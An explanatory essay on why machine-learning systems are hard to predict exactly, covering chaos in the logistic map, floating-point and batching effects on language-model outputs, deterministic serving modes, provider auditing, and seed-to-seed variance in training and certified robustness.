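# Stochastic and deterministic systems: why learning systems resist exact prediction, and how their behaviour can be verified

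## What deterministic, random and predictable mean

In a deterministic system, the present state and the input fix what happens next. In a stochastic system, several next states are possible, and the present state and input fix only the probability of each. Physicists and engineers have long classed a planet's orbit as deterministic and radioactive decay as stochastic. Machine learning fits this scheme badly. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists entirely of arithmetic, which is deterministic. Yet the people who build a network usually cannot predict how it will respond to a new input. Two training runs of the same code can produce different networks, and some systems keep changing after deployment.

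Predictability matters most where software controls something physical. An engineer who wants a neural network to move an aircraft's control surfaces or a chemical plant's valves has to convince other people that it will behave as intended, even in situations nobody has tried. How much proof, testing and supervision can help depends on where the variation in its behaviour comes from, and the everyday words "random" and "unpredictable" are used for several different sources.

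### Update rules and probabilities

The usual way to write a deterministic system that moves in steps is as an update rule:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, x(t) is the outside input at that step, and F is a function, so each pair of state and input has exactly one next state. For example, suppose that every minute a tenth of the water in a tank drains away and a pump adds x litres (a negative x means pumping out). The rule is s(t+1) = 0.9 s(t) + x(t). Every run that starts at 100 litres with x = 5 goes to 95, then 90.5, then 86.45 litres.

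A stochastic process has a probability distribution over next states in place of F. Suppose the pump has a one in ten chance of jamming each minute. If the level is 100 litres and x = 5, the next level is 95 litres with probability 0.9 and 90 litres with probability 0.1. We can calculate the average next level, 94.5 litres, but not which of the two levels will occur.

Whether a system looks deterministic depends on whether the description of its state is complete. If the jams come from a loose cable, including the cable's position in the state may make the tank deterministic again, while someone who leaves it out will still see a stochastic system. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, counts the world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything afterwards. Hoefer explains that this has to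 mean the whole world, because the state of the solar system a month ago did not fix what someone sees in the sky tonight. Starlight has come in from outside since then. In an engineered system, x(t) likewise has to include everything that affects later behaviour, even if it comes from outside.

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, call a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and reserve "stochastic" for cases that probability theory can handle. Their example of a non-deterministic process that is not stochastic is PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, which chooses the fastest way to execute code during a run. Those choices can alter the result, and they follow no distribution that anyone has specified. An engineer can still count how often each result occurs, but has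 no guarantee that the frequencies will stay the same.

### Deterministic but not predictable

A system is predictable if an observer can work out its behaviour in advance with the information and computing power available. It is reproducible if running it again under stated conditions gives the same output. Neither is the same as being deterministic, though people easily confuse them, partly because of how Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism in 1820. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in the universe and could therefore calculate the whole future. That intelligence has perfect measurements and unlimited computing power. Hoefer concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, for observers with neither, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

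The logistic map, x → 4x(1−x), shows this with one line of arithmetic. It is a version of an equation that the biologist Robert May made famous in 1976 as a toy model of animal populations. Starting from 0.2, it gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, then 0.9216, and so on, always between 0 and 1. A second run starts from 0.200001 instead.

| Step | Run from 0.2 | Run from 0.200001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
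| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.585421 | 0.585381 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.147837 | 0.148746 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 0.003936 | 0.010723 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 0.232 | 0.544 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.031 | 0.79 |

For the first ten steps, either run predicts the other very accurately. By step 20, one is near the top of the range and the other is near the bottom, and from then on neither is useful for predicting the other.

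The reason is trigonometric. If we write x as sin²φ, then 4x(1−x) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ), so each step of the map doubles the angle φ. The two starting angles differ by about 0.00000125 radians. After twenty doublings, the difference is about 1.3 radians, and a quarter turn (1.57 radians) is enough to take sin² from 0 to 1.

Measured in x itself, the gap grows by a factor of 2.4 in the first step, 1.12 in the second and 3.37 in the third, but over a long run the typical factor is 2. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, derives this from the map's Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. Here it equals log 2, so an initial error ε becomes roughly 2ⁿε after n steps. In Knill's example, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁶, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, reaches the size of the whole range at about step 53. That start is ten decimal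 digits more precise than the one in the table, but the added precision extends the forecast by only 33 steps. A forecast a thousand steps ahead would need the starting value to about 300 decimal places.

Mathematicians call behaviour like this chaos, which they define as deterministic. Error growth alone does not make a system chaotic. *Chaos* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the counterexample x → 1.1x, where gaps also grow exponentially but a one per cent error in the starting value stays at one per cent, so forecasts remain usable. The logistic map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 and also folds it back onto itself, so distant values land next to each other and neighbours end up far apart.

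Even so, much about the map remains predictable. For almost every starting value, it spends about 20 per cent of its steps in the bottom tenth of the range and only about 6 per cent in the middle tenth. Someone who cannot predict the value at step 500 can therefore still estimate how likely it is to fall in a given part of the range.

### Random-looking but exactly repeatable

A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic program whose output looks random. John von Neumann described an early one in 1949: square a four-digit number, pad the result to eight digits, and keep the middle four. Starting from 1234, the square is 01522756, so the next number is 5227, and after that come 3215, 3362 and 3030. The list looks haphazard, but everyone who starts from 1234 gets the same one. The starting number is the seed. (This is a poor generator, because sooner or later it sticks on one number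 or falls into a loop. Modern generators take far longer to repeat themselves, and they too give the same sequence again from the same seed.)

Whether a pseudorandom number generator's output is predictable depends on what the observer knows. Someone with the seed and the rule can list every number in advance, while someone who sees only the output may have no way to predict the next one. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, note that the output of some generators can't be predicted with any realistic amount of computing power. They also explain that programmers want numbers that are both unpredictable and repeatable, because they can't properly test software unless they can reproduce what it did.

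The same paper illustrates the point about observers with a robot hand that throws a die in a closed room without draughts. An onlooker who films the moment of release can, in principle, have a computer calculate from the film which face will land uppermost. A second onlooker is not allowed to record the throw and knows only the rough range of speeds and angles. The physics is the same, but for this onlooker the throw is a game of chance, with a probability of one sixth for each face if the ranges are wide enough.

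Stochastic systems can also have highly predictable totals. A million tosses of a fair coin will give between 499,000 and 501,000 heads about 95 times in 100, even though the result of each toss is uncertain.

Fixing a program's seed reproduces only the randomness that the program draws on purpose, so it does not guarantee the same result twice. Ladkin and colleagues list further conditions. The hardware must have no intermittent faults, and the system must not read a clock or carry over memory from earlier use, such as a database. It must also be free of race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. They attribute the patient deaths from the Therac-25 radiation machines to a fault of this kind. With neural networks, rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic can also change the result. They add that, in practice, people can rarely be certain that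 nothing about a system or its surroundings has changed. A claim of reproducibility therefore means little unless it names the conditions. Keeping the seed, machine and software versions the same gives much more assurance of an identical result than keeping only the seed the same.

### One set of readings, two models

Even a large amount of data often cannot reveal whether a system is deterministic or stochastic. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl shows this in *Determinism and Indeterminism* with the logistic map, scaled so that its values run from 0 to 30 and represent the daily temperature in London.

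The readings look random if the meteorologist's thermometer registers only eight temperature bands. Werndl makes the bands unequal (the lowest runs from 0 to 1.14 degrees, the fourth from 9.26 to 15) so that the map's temperatures fall in each equally often in the long run. Whatever the present band, the next day's reading falls in one of two bands, each with probability one half. The lowest band is followed by itself or the second, and the fourth by the seventh or eighth. Earlier readings don't change these probabilities, so this is exactly a Markov model, a stochastic process in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one. A person with a coin and a table of the eight bands could produce records with the same statistics, and no number of readings would show which source produced them.

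The bands create the randomness because a band does not specify the exact temperature within it, and that exact temperature determines what comes next. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (Nolland, 2025) uses a simpler relative of the map, "double x and drop the whole-number part", and records only whether x is in the lower or upper half of the interval from 0 to 1. In binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, so the record lists the digits of the starting number, one per step. If the starting number is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, those digits have exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses, and their randomness comes entirely from the starting number rather than the rule.

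Werndl's general argument starts with a deterministic model, a probability distribution over its states, and an observation function Φ that maps every state to one of finitely many readings. The sequence Φ(s(0)), Φ(s(1)), Φ(s(2)) and so on is a stochastic process, and by construction it gives every possible record of readings the same probability as the deterministic model does. The result is not trivial, because in many cases the probabilities are not all 0 or 1. Werndl's earlier paper, *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2013), proves the converse, that every stochastic process has a deterministic counterpart. The converse is less impressive than it sounds, because one can always construct a counterpart by encoding the entire history of the process in the initial state. Nolland reports that Werndl calls this construction a "cheat".

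A better thermometer would not always settle whether a process is deterministic or stochastic. Many deterministic models, including the logistic map, can be approximated as closely as desired by a Markov model, except on a set of cases whose probability can be made as small as desired. Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss published results of this kind in 1991. Werndl accepts the objection that the rare disagreements might come at regular intervals, which an observer would notice. This objection does not apply to the logistic map, where the exceptional cases have probability zero. Andrei Kolmogorov had earlier hoped that a measure of how much new information a process generates would separate the deterministic models of science from the stochastic ones. It did not, because many Newtonian systems generate new information just as coin tosses do.

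Werndl argues that the choice between a deterministic and a stochastic model depends on what observations are possible. If measurements can always become finer, the deterministic model is better, since it covers every level of detail while each Markov model works only down to its own. If there are no states beyond the eight bands, the stochastic model is better, because the deterministic one includes states that do not exist. We usually cannot tell with today's instruments which is the case, and Werndl then appeals to indirect evidence. A deterministic model that follows from a well-confirmed theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, is supported by that theory's successes elsewhere, while a stochastic model made by coarsening it is not. This seems right, but it needs a well-confirmed theory in the background. Nolland is more sceptical and would commit only to what all the equivalent models share,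 namely the possible histories and their probabilities. On that view, "deterministic" may describe a model without describing anything in the world.

Software is an easier case than the weather in one respect, because its rules can be read and so nobody doubts that a deterministic description exists. The choice of model then depends on what an observer can measure and compute, and on what the observer wants to know. In their paper, Ladkin and colleagues dispute the reasoning of engineers who say that deterministic software cannot have a failure probability. Suppose a program has 10,000 possible inputs, all equally likely, and fails on 3 of them. Its probability of failure per use is 0.0003, even though it fails every time it receives one of those three inputs. If the mix of inputs changes, that probability can change too, even though the code is the same.

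### Neural networks, controllers and learning in use

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor. The parameters θ, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network responds, and a large network has billions or more. A network with a single unit could be f(x; θ) = max(0, θ₁x + θ₂). Real networks feed the outputs of many such units into further layers. Rounding aside, a network with fixed θ gives one output for each input.

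Training sets the parameters θ. Usually, a program gives them random starting values, then runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats the steps after the first many times. Cooper and colleagues stress that the finished model is deterministic while the procedure that produces it is not. In their invented example, a lender trains a model to predict credit scores by running the same code several times on different subsets of the data. Each applicant then has a distribution of possible scores, and two applicants who get different scores from one model may get the same score from another.

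A controller reads measurements of a physical process and chooses actions that affect it. Suppose the water tank should stay at 100 litres. A simple controller reads the level s and sets the pump to x = 10 + θ(100 − s), where the 10 replaces the water that drains out when the tank is at 100 litres. This is a feedback loop, because the pump changes the level and the controller then reads the new level. A controller's mistake therefore affects its later inputs, unlike a network's mislabelling of one photograph, which has no effect on the next.

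Together, the controller's rule and the tank's rule multiply the shortfall by 0.9 − θ each minute. With θ = 0.5, a shortfall of 20 litres shrinks to 8 and then 3.2. With θ = 2, the same shortfall becomes an excess of 22 litres, then a shortfall of 24.2, and the swings keep growing.

The controller is a frozen model if its parameters θ stay the same in use, however much training went into it, and a learning system if they keep changing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the two "learned AI" and "learning AI"; others call the second online or continual learning. A chatbot that answers differently late in a conversation can still be a frozen model, since the conversation so far is part of its input x.

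A learning system also has a rule for updating θ. The system may still be deterministic, but its complete state now consists of the water level and θ. Someone who watches only the level will see the same reading lead to different actions on different days, as with the loose cable. To reproduce what the controller did on Tuesday, an engineer needs Tuesday's θ, which depends on the controller's entire history.

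Verification means establishing, by proof or by testing, that a system meets a stated requirement. For the tank, the requirement could be that the level returns to 100 litres from any starting point. With a frozen controller, a one-line proof shows that the tank meets this requirement whenever 0.9 − θ lies between −1 and 1, which means θ between −0.1 and 1.9. A proof that covers every case in a stated set is called a certificate. This certificate applies to the tank as the equations describe it, so it does not cover faults the equations leave out, such as a jammed pump.

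With a learning controller, a proof for θ = 0.5 no longer applies after the first update. An engineer could instead prove that the learning rule always keeps θ between 0 and 1.8. The shortfall would then lose at least a tenth of its size every minute, however θ changes within that range. The tank is an easy case because it has only one quantity to control. In systems with more than one, switching between two settings that are each stable can make the whole system unstable, and useful limits on θ are much harder to find.

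Assurance is the evidence and argument that engineers offer to justify confidence in a system. It includes proofs, test results, records of how they built the system, and the reasoning that connects these to the claim of safety. Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a product meets its safety requirements. Despite the similar name, a mathematical certificate is at most one item in the evidence that a regulator considers.

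## Why fixed models and repeated training runs still give varying results

A chatbot with frozen parameters usually still gives different answers to the same question. Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness, which fixing the random seed removes. The rest comes from rounding and persists even with a fixed seed.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate code then picks one token and adds it to the text. Two answers can therefore differ because the code picked different tokens or because the network computed different scores.

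### Deliberate randomness and rounding

Chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, which makes their text more varied. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the method that most current serving software uses. The code adds a random number to every score and takes the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓ(i) + T·g(i)

Here ℓ(i) is the score of token i, g(i) is its random number, and T is a setting called the temperature. The random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, so the same seed always gives the same g(i). Setting T to 0 removes the random numbers, so the code always takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding.

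Either measure removes the deliberate randomness. The remaining variation often comes from how the server carries out the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains for AI agents. The scores ℓ(i) are computed from very long sums, and a computer does not always get the same total for the same sum.

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, much like scientific notation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company put out in September 2025, explains the consequences with three-digit numbers. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but with three digits the computer has to store 1250. Every addition can lose something in this way, and what it loses depends on which numbers meet first. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while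 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. (1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The numbers that a computer can store near it are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect.)

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that cancel exactly, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals, all close to zero. A neural network's computation consists largely of sums with hundreds or thousands of terms.

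### From server load to a different text

This doesn't yet explain why a computer would add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Some programs for graphics processing units (GPUs) do so because of a race condition. A GPU has many cores working in parallel, and if each core adds its part to the total as soon as it is ready, the order depends on which one finishes first. This is a popular explanation for varying results, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, it doesn't apply when a typical language model generates text, because the GPU programs involved, known as kernels, don't add numbers in that way. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

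The order of addition can change because of other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, which vary in size with how busy it is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a request is alone in its batch, using one processor for the sum would leave half of the GPU idle, so the software splits the work. One processor computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the GPU then adds the two results. With four requests in the batch, there is enough work to keep the GPU busy without splitting the sums, so each request's sum goes to a single processor, which adds the numbers one after another.

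Suppose the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, again with three digits. Adding them in two pairs gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Adding them one after another gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Both results differ from the exact answer of 101.2, but neither is caused by a malfunction.

If the same requests arrived in the same batches, the server would return exactly the same outputs, but each user sees only their own request. In the update rule for a deterministic system, the other users' requests are part of the input x(t), so the server looks stochastic to anyone who leaves them out. A calculation is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the rest of the batch, and most GPU kernels lack this property.

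A slightly different score matters only if it changes which token scores highest. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small language model over 32,640 positions in fixed texts, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19 per cent. At all 62, the two highest scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3 per cent of all positions. When they repeated the run one text at a time, nothing changed.

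How often batching changes a model's top token depends heavily on the number format. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps so few digits that scores between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625, so ties and near-ties are common. In a second experiment on the same model, batching changed the top token at 320 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in a finer 16-bit format, and at none in 32-bit arithmetic, which takes about twice the memory and computation.

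A change at one position in a hundred can affect many answers, because answers are long. If each token independently had a 1 per cent chance of changing, an answer of 100 tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one change. In the same paper, 53.8 per cent of answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between running the problem alone and running it in a batch.

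Once two answers differ by a token, the network generates the rest of each from different text, so they soon diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again under a load of six requests per second, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first mismatch most pairs had hardly any further stretch in common.

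Thinking Machines Lab gives the best-known demonstration of this variation and its cause. It asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

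These experiments used greedy decoding, which makes the effect easy to see, but rounding also affects answers that are sampled at random. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that four models gave to each token while the rest of the batch varied, on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, by similar amounts in all four models. The distribution that tokens are sampled from therefore differs slightly from run to run, and at temperatures above 0, users will seldom be able to tell the effects of rounding from ordinary sampling.

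### Caches and images

*Defeating Nondeterminism* mentions that the cache, like batching, can change the order of addition. The cache stores intermediate results so that a server can skip text it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the cache's effect by sending every request alone, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. The workload was 80 episodes in which an AI agent uses software tools over several turns. Agents benefit a lot from a cache because they send the whole conversation again at every step.

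When cached results were not reused, repeated runs gave identical tokens and reported probabilities in all ten set-ups. With reuse, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B diverged from the uncached run in 37.4 per cent of episodes at 16-bit precision. The rate was 82.5 per cent when its weights were stored in about four bits each, as people often do to run models on their own machines. When the same four-bit weights went through 16-bit kernels, the rate was not detectably different from the 16-bit one, so most of the increase comes from the arithmetic usually used with four-bit weights rather than the lower precision of the weights.

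The experiment also shows that a fixed model can run inside a system that changes. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs repeated exactly too. The cache is part of the server's state, like the loose cable on the water tank's pump, and the user can't control it, even by fixing the seed. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy, so an average score alone would not have revealed the effect.

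Image generators have the same problem, and the differences are visible. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with the same prompt and seed, once alone and once in a batch. Repeating a run exactly, including the batch, always gave bit-identical pictures. Changing only the batch changed nearly all of them, though by very different amounts. HiDream-O1's images stayed identical in two number formats but changed clearly in an 8-bit floating-point format. SDXL's images all changed, but only slightly. All 100 Emu3.5 pictures changed, and their average structural similarity to the originals was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. The new pictures were usually as good as the old ones, but some prompts with digits and counters came out visibly worse. Moving to another type of GPU changed the pictures about as much as changing the batch did.

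### One order, an exact replica or a tolerance

The most direct remedy is to make the computer add numbers in the same order every time. This was the fix in the Feynman experiment, but it slows the software down. On one GPU, a batch of 1,000 shorter answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, which improvements reduced to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, based on the same work, for the widely used serving program SGLang. Its rival vLLM also has one.

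Gond and colleagues measured how much one request for a reproducible answer can slow a shared server. Ten ordinary requests ran at 845 tokens per second in total, and an eleventh raised this to 931. If the eleventh needed a reproducible answer, all eleven had to use slower kernels, and the total fell to 415. They propose instead generating text with the fast kernels, checking it afterwards in blocks of fixed size, and redoing whatever fails. Requests that don't need reproducibility are then not slowed down to provide it.

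Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the batches instead. Most fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. The server therefore processes each new prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size while it generates the answers. This gave 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. However, padding wastes computation when the server has few requests. In a test with a single active request, the method became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the fixed batch size exceeded 64.

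The "deterministic modes" of vLLM and SGLang fulfil their guarantee only for some models and settings. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes by comparing the scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the cache and the way the software split the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the last bit does not necessarily change the words in the output.

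Qin and colleagues also defined what makes a serving system deterministic. Given fixed weights, number formats, software and hardware, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler must always get identical scores and tokens at every position that both reach. They built a system, also called Vosti, and gave a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition, assuming among other things that the compiler works correctly. The definition requires only that results match, so a system that returned the same wrong scores every time would satisfy it.

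None of these methods guarantees the same result on a different chip. Someone without the original type of hardware could instead check a computation by reproducing that hardware's arithmetic exactly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this for the matrix multiplication units of three generations of NVIDIA GPU, whose rounding and order of addition NVIDIA has only partly documented.

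Researchers worked out how the chips add by giving them specially chosen numbers. To find how many digits a chip keeps, they had it add 1, −1 and a tiny number, and made the tiny number smaller until it vanished from the total. To find the order of addition, they filled some positions with very large numbers that cancel each other, and compared the total with the total they got with zeros there. If the two totals agree, the chip must add those positions together before anything else. Ampere chips add the running total and the first eight products, and then the other eight. The newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

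A program on an ordinary processor that follows these rules matched the GPUs to the last bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and also on 4096 × 4096 matrices. The paper opens with a short product that comes to 0 on one NVIDIA GPU, the L40S, and to 0.0020 on another, the A100. That example is a little puzzling, since the paper later finds that the two generations add in the same way. Hawkeye requires no changes to the original computation, which runs at full speed. Any discrepancy would then be evidence of an error or of cheating, with no allowance for rounding. So far, though, Hawkeye reproduces only multiplications, not whole models. The rules for other operations, such as the attention step in language models, would have to be worked out in the same way. An auditor would presumably also have to know how the serving software had divided up the sums, which can depend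 on what else was in the batch.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that the results will differ a little and test whether they differ by more than they should. In their setting, a customer pays for a certain model and wants to know that the provider really runs it. The customer, or an auditor, feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. The score for a position is 0 if that token matches the provider's, and otherwise it is the gap between the two tokens' totals ℓ(i) + T·g(i). The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on various machines.

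This works because the seed is shared; otherwise, a great many texts would be plausible outputs of the model. When the seed is the same, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly, and the remaining positions usually have only two or three candidates. A secret switch to four-bit weights by the provider would be almost perfectly detectable after 300 tokens. Detecting a cache stored at lower precision takes roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

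Smaller deviations can fall within the tolerance and go undetected. When the honest runs for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came from two types of GPU, the standard test could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. It also missed a simulated fault that chose at random between the top two tokens 1 per cent of the time, although other ways of combining the scores detected it. For the same model, one honest implementation differed from the others by as much as the low-precision cache did, so the researchers excluded that implementation from the main comparison. The auditor therefore partly decides how much noise is acceptable.

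The best approach depends on what someone needs to show. Checking that outputs match within a tolerance is enough to catch a provider who takes shortcuts on every answer, and it works across different hardware today. It is unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one input in a million, because such a fault would barely change an average over a few thousand tokens. To investigate a single bad output, an engineer needs to repeat it exactly, and fixing the order of arithmetic is the more mature way to do that. Exact repeats are easier to get from controllers than from chatbots. A controller that has its own processor and receives one set of readings at a time doesn't have to handle other users' requests, and its engineers can choose the hardware and keep it. They would still have to repeat their checks after moving to a new chip.

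Another approach is to change the model instead of the arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models further to widen the gap between the top two scores. This reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The resulting model also has new parameters, so it may not behave like the old one in other respects.

### Training the same network again

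Rounding changes individual outputs of a frozen model, but during training it changes the parameters, which affect everything the model does. The training program also chooses random starting values, shuffles the examples and, with images, often crops and flips them at random. The GPU library may also add numbers in a varying order, because in some kernels used for training the order depends on which core finishes first.

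Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested these sources separately. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times to sort small photographs into ten categories, varying only that source.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Photographs on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
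| Starting values | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of arithmetic in the GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Completely new starting values did not matter more than rounding, which in one test changed the result of a single operation by only 0.003 per cent. To see how small a change could still affect the outcome, Summers and Dinneen kept everything else fixed and altered one starting weight by the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. At the end of training, both were about 90 per cent accurate, but they were different networks. Over many runs, one-bit changes produced roughly as much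 variation as any other source.

This resembles the logistic map, where a difference in the sixth decimal place grows to dominate the result within twenty steps. Any disturbance, however small, grows until the runs stop moving further apart, so its original size hardly matters and all the rows of the table look alike. The variation was nearly as large when the runs were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, so it does not depend on the first few steps being especially sensitive. Networks with only a single layer stayed close to their undisturbed counterparts throughout.

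Two networks that are each right about 90 per cent of the time still disagree on more than one photograph in ten. One network's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to the other's. A small language model showed the same pattern, with disagreement on about 17 per cent of predictions.

Later work mostly confirms that overall accuracy is stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) summarises two such studies. In 2021, David Picard trained a larger image network with 50 seeds and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, with half a point between the best seed and the worst. In 2023, Keller Jordan reported that seeds which do well on one set of test images do no better than average on another, with a correlation of only 3.1 per cent. If so, much of the apparent difference in accuracy between seeds is due to chance in which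 images the test set contains.

### Proofs that depend on the seed

Le and Cao asked whether the same stability holds for properties that engineers can prove, and they chose to study local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x, for a given ε, if changing each pixel of x by at most ε never changes the class the network assigns. There are far too many such altered images to test one by one, so a program called a verifier tries to prove mathematically that the class stays the same for all of them. Each successful proof is a certificate for one network, one image and one ε.

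They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They stopped each training run when accuracy on the test images reached 99.4 per cent, to make the networks comparable. Then they gave each network to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, with the same 100 test images and a limit of five minutes per proof. They repeated this with ten networks that detect frost in a NASA dataset of pictures of the surface of Mars, with a target accuracy of 84 per cent. They also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether networks with many proofs in one half had many in the other.

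| Dataset | ε | Average number of images proved robust, out of 100 | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
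| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, the standard deviation of their certified robustness was about 500 times as large. A network one standard deviation above the average would be proven robust on 83 of the 100 images, and a network one standard deviation below it on only 25. The widest gap between two seeds was 83 images. An engineer could not have told from the accuracy figures whether a training run had produced a network with high or low certified robustness.

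This evidence has limits. The spread is bound to be largest at middling values of ε, because the verifier can prove nearly everything when ε is tiny and nearly nothing when it is large. Le and Cao acknowledge that the study is small, with ten seeds and a single network design. Verifiers also occasionally return wrong verdicts. A missing proof does not always mean that the network is fragile there, since the verifier may have run out of time. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how hard the networks are to analyse, although a network that is hard to analyse is not much better than a fragile one for an engineer who needs the certificates.

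Le and Cao also review eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 that report better certified robustness. The improvements range from about 2 to 9.85 percentage points, all smaller than the largest standard deviations in the table, and none of the papers gives confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such results are likely to be unconvincing, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

The ten networks had ordinary training, whereas work on certified robustness generally uses training methods designed to make proofs succeed, whose results may vary less from seed to seed. For the Mars networks, the comparison also relies on the largest of six standard deviations. Even that one is only barely significantly larger than an improvement of 8.5 points (p = 0.046), and it is not significantly larger than 9.85. It is still reasonable to demand confidence intervals.

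An engineer could train ten networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test images, and that a seed that does well on those images may not do well on others. On MNIST, seeds performed consistently, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the two halves. On the Mars pictures the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so a network that came first on one half could easily be mediocre on the other. The objection is right about images the verifier has not examined, but it does not affect the certificates. If the verifier has proved that a network is robust at 90 particular images, that remains true however the engineer chose the network.

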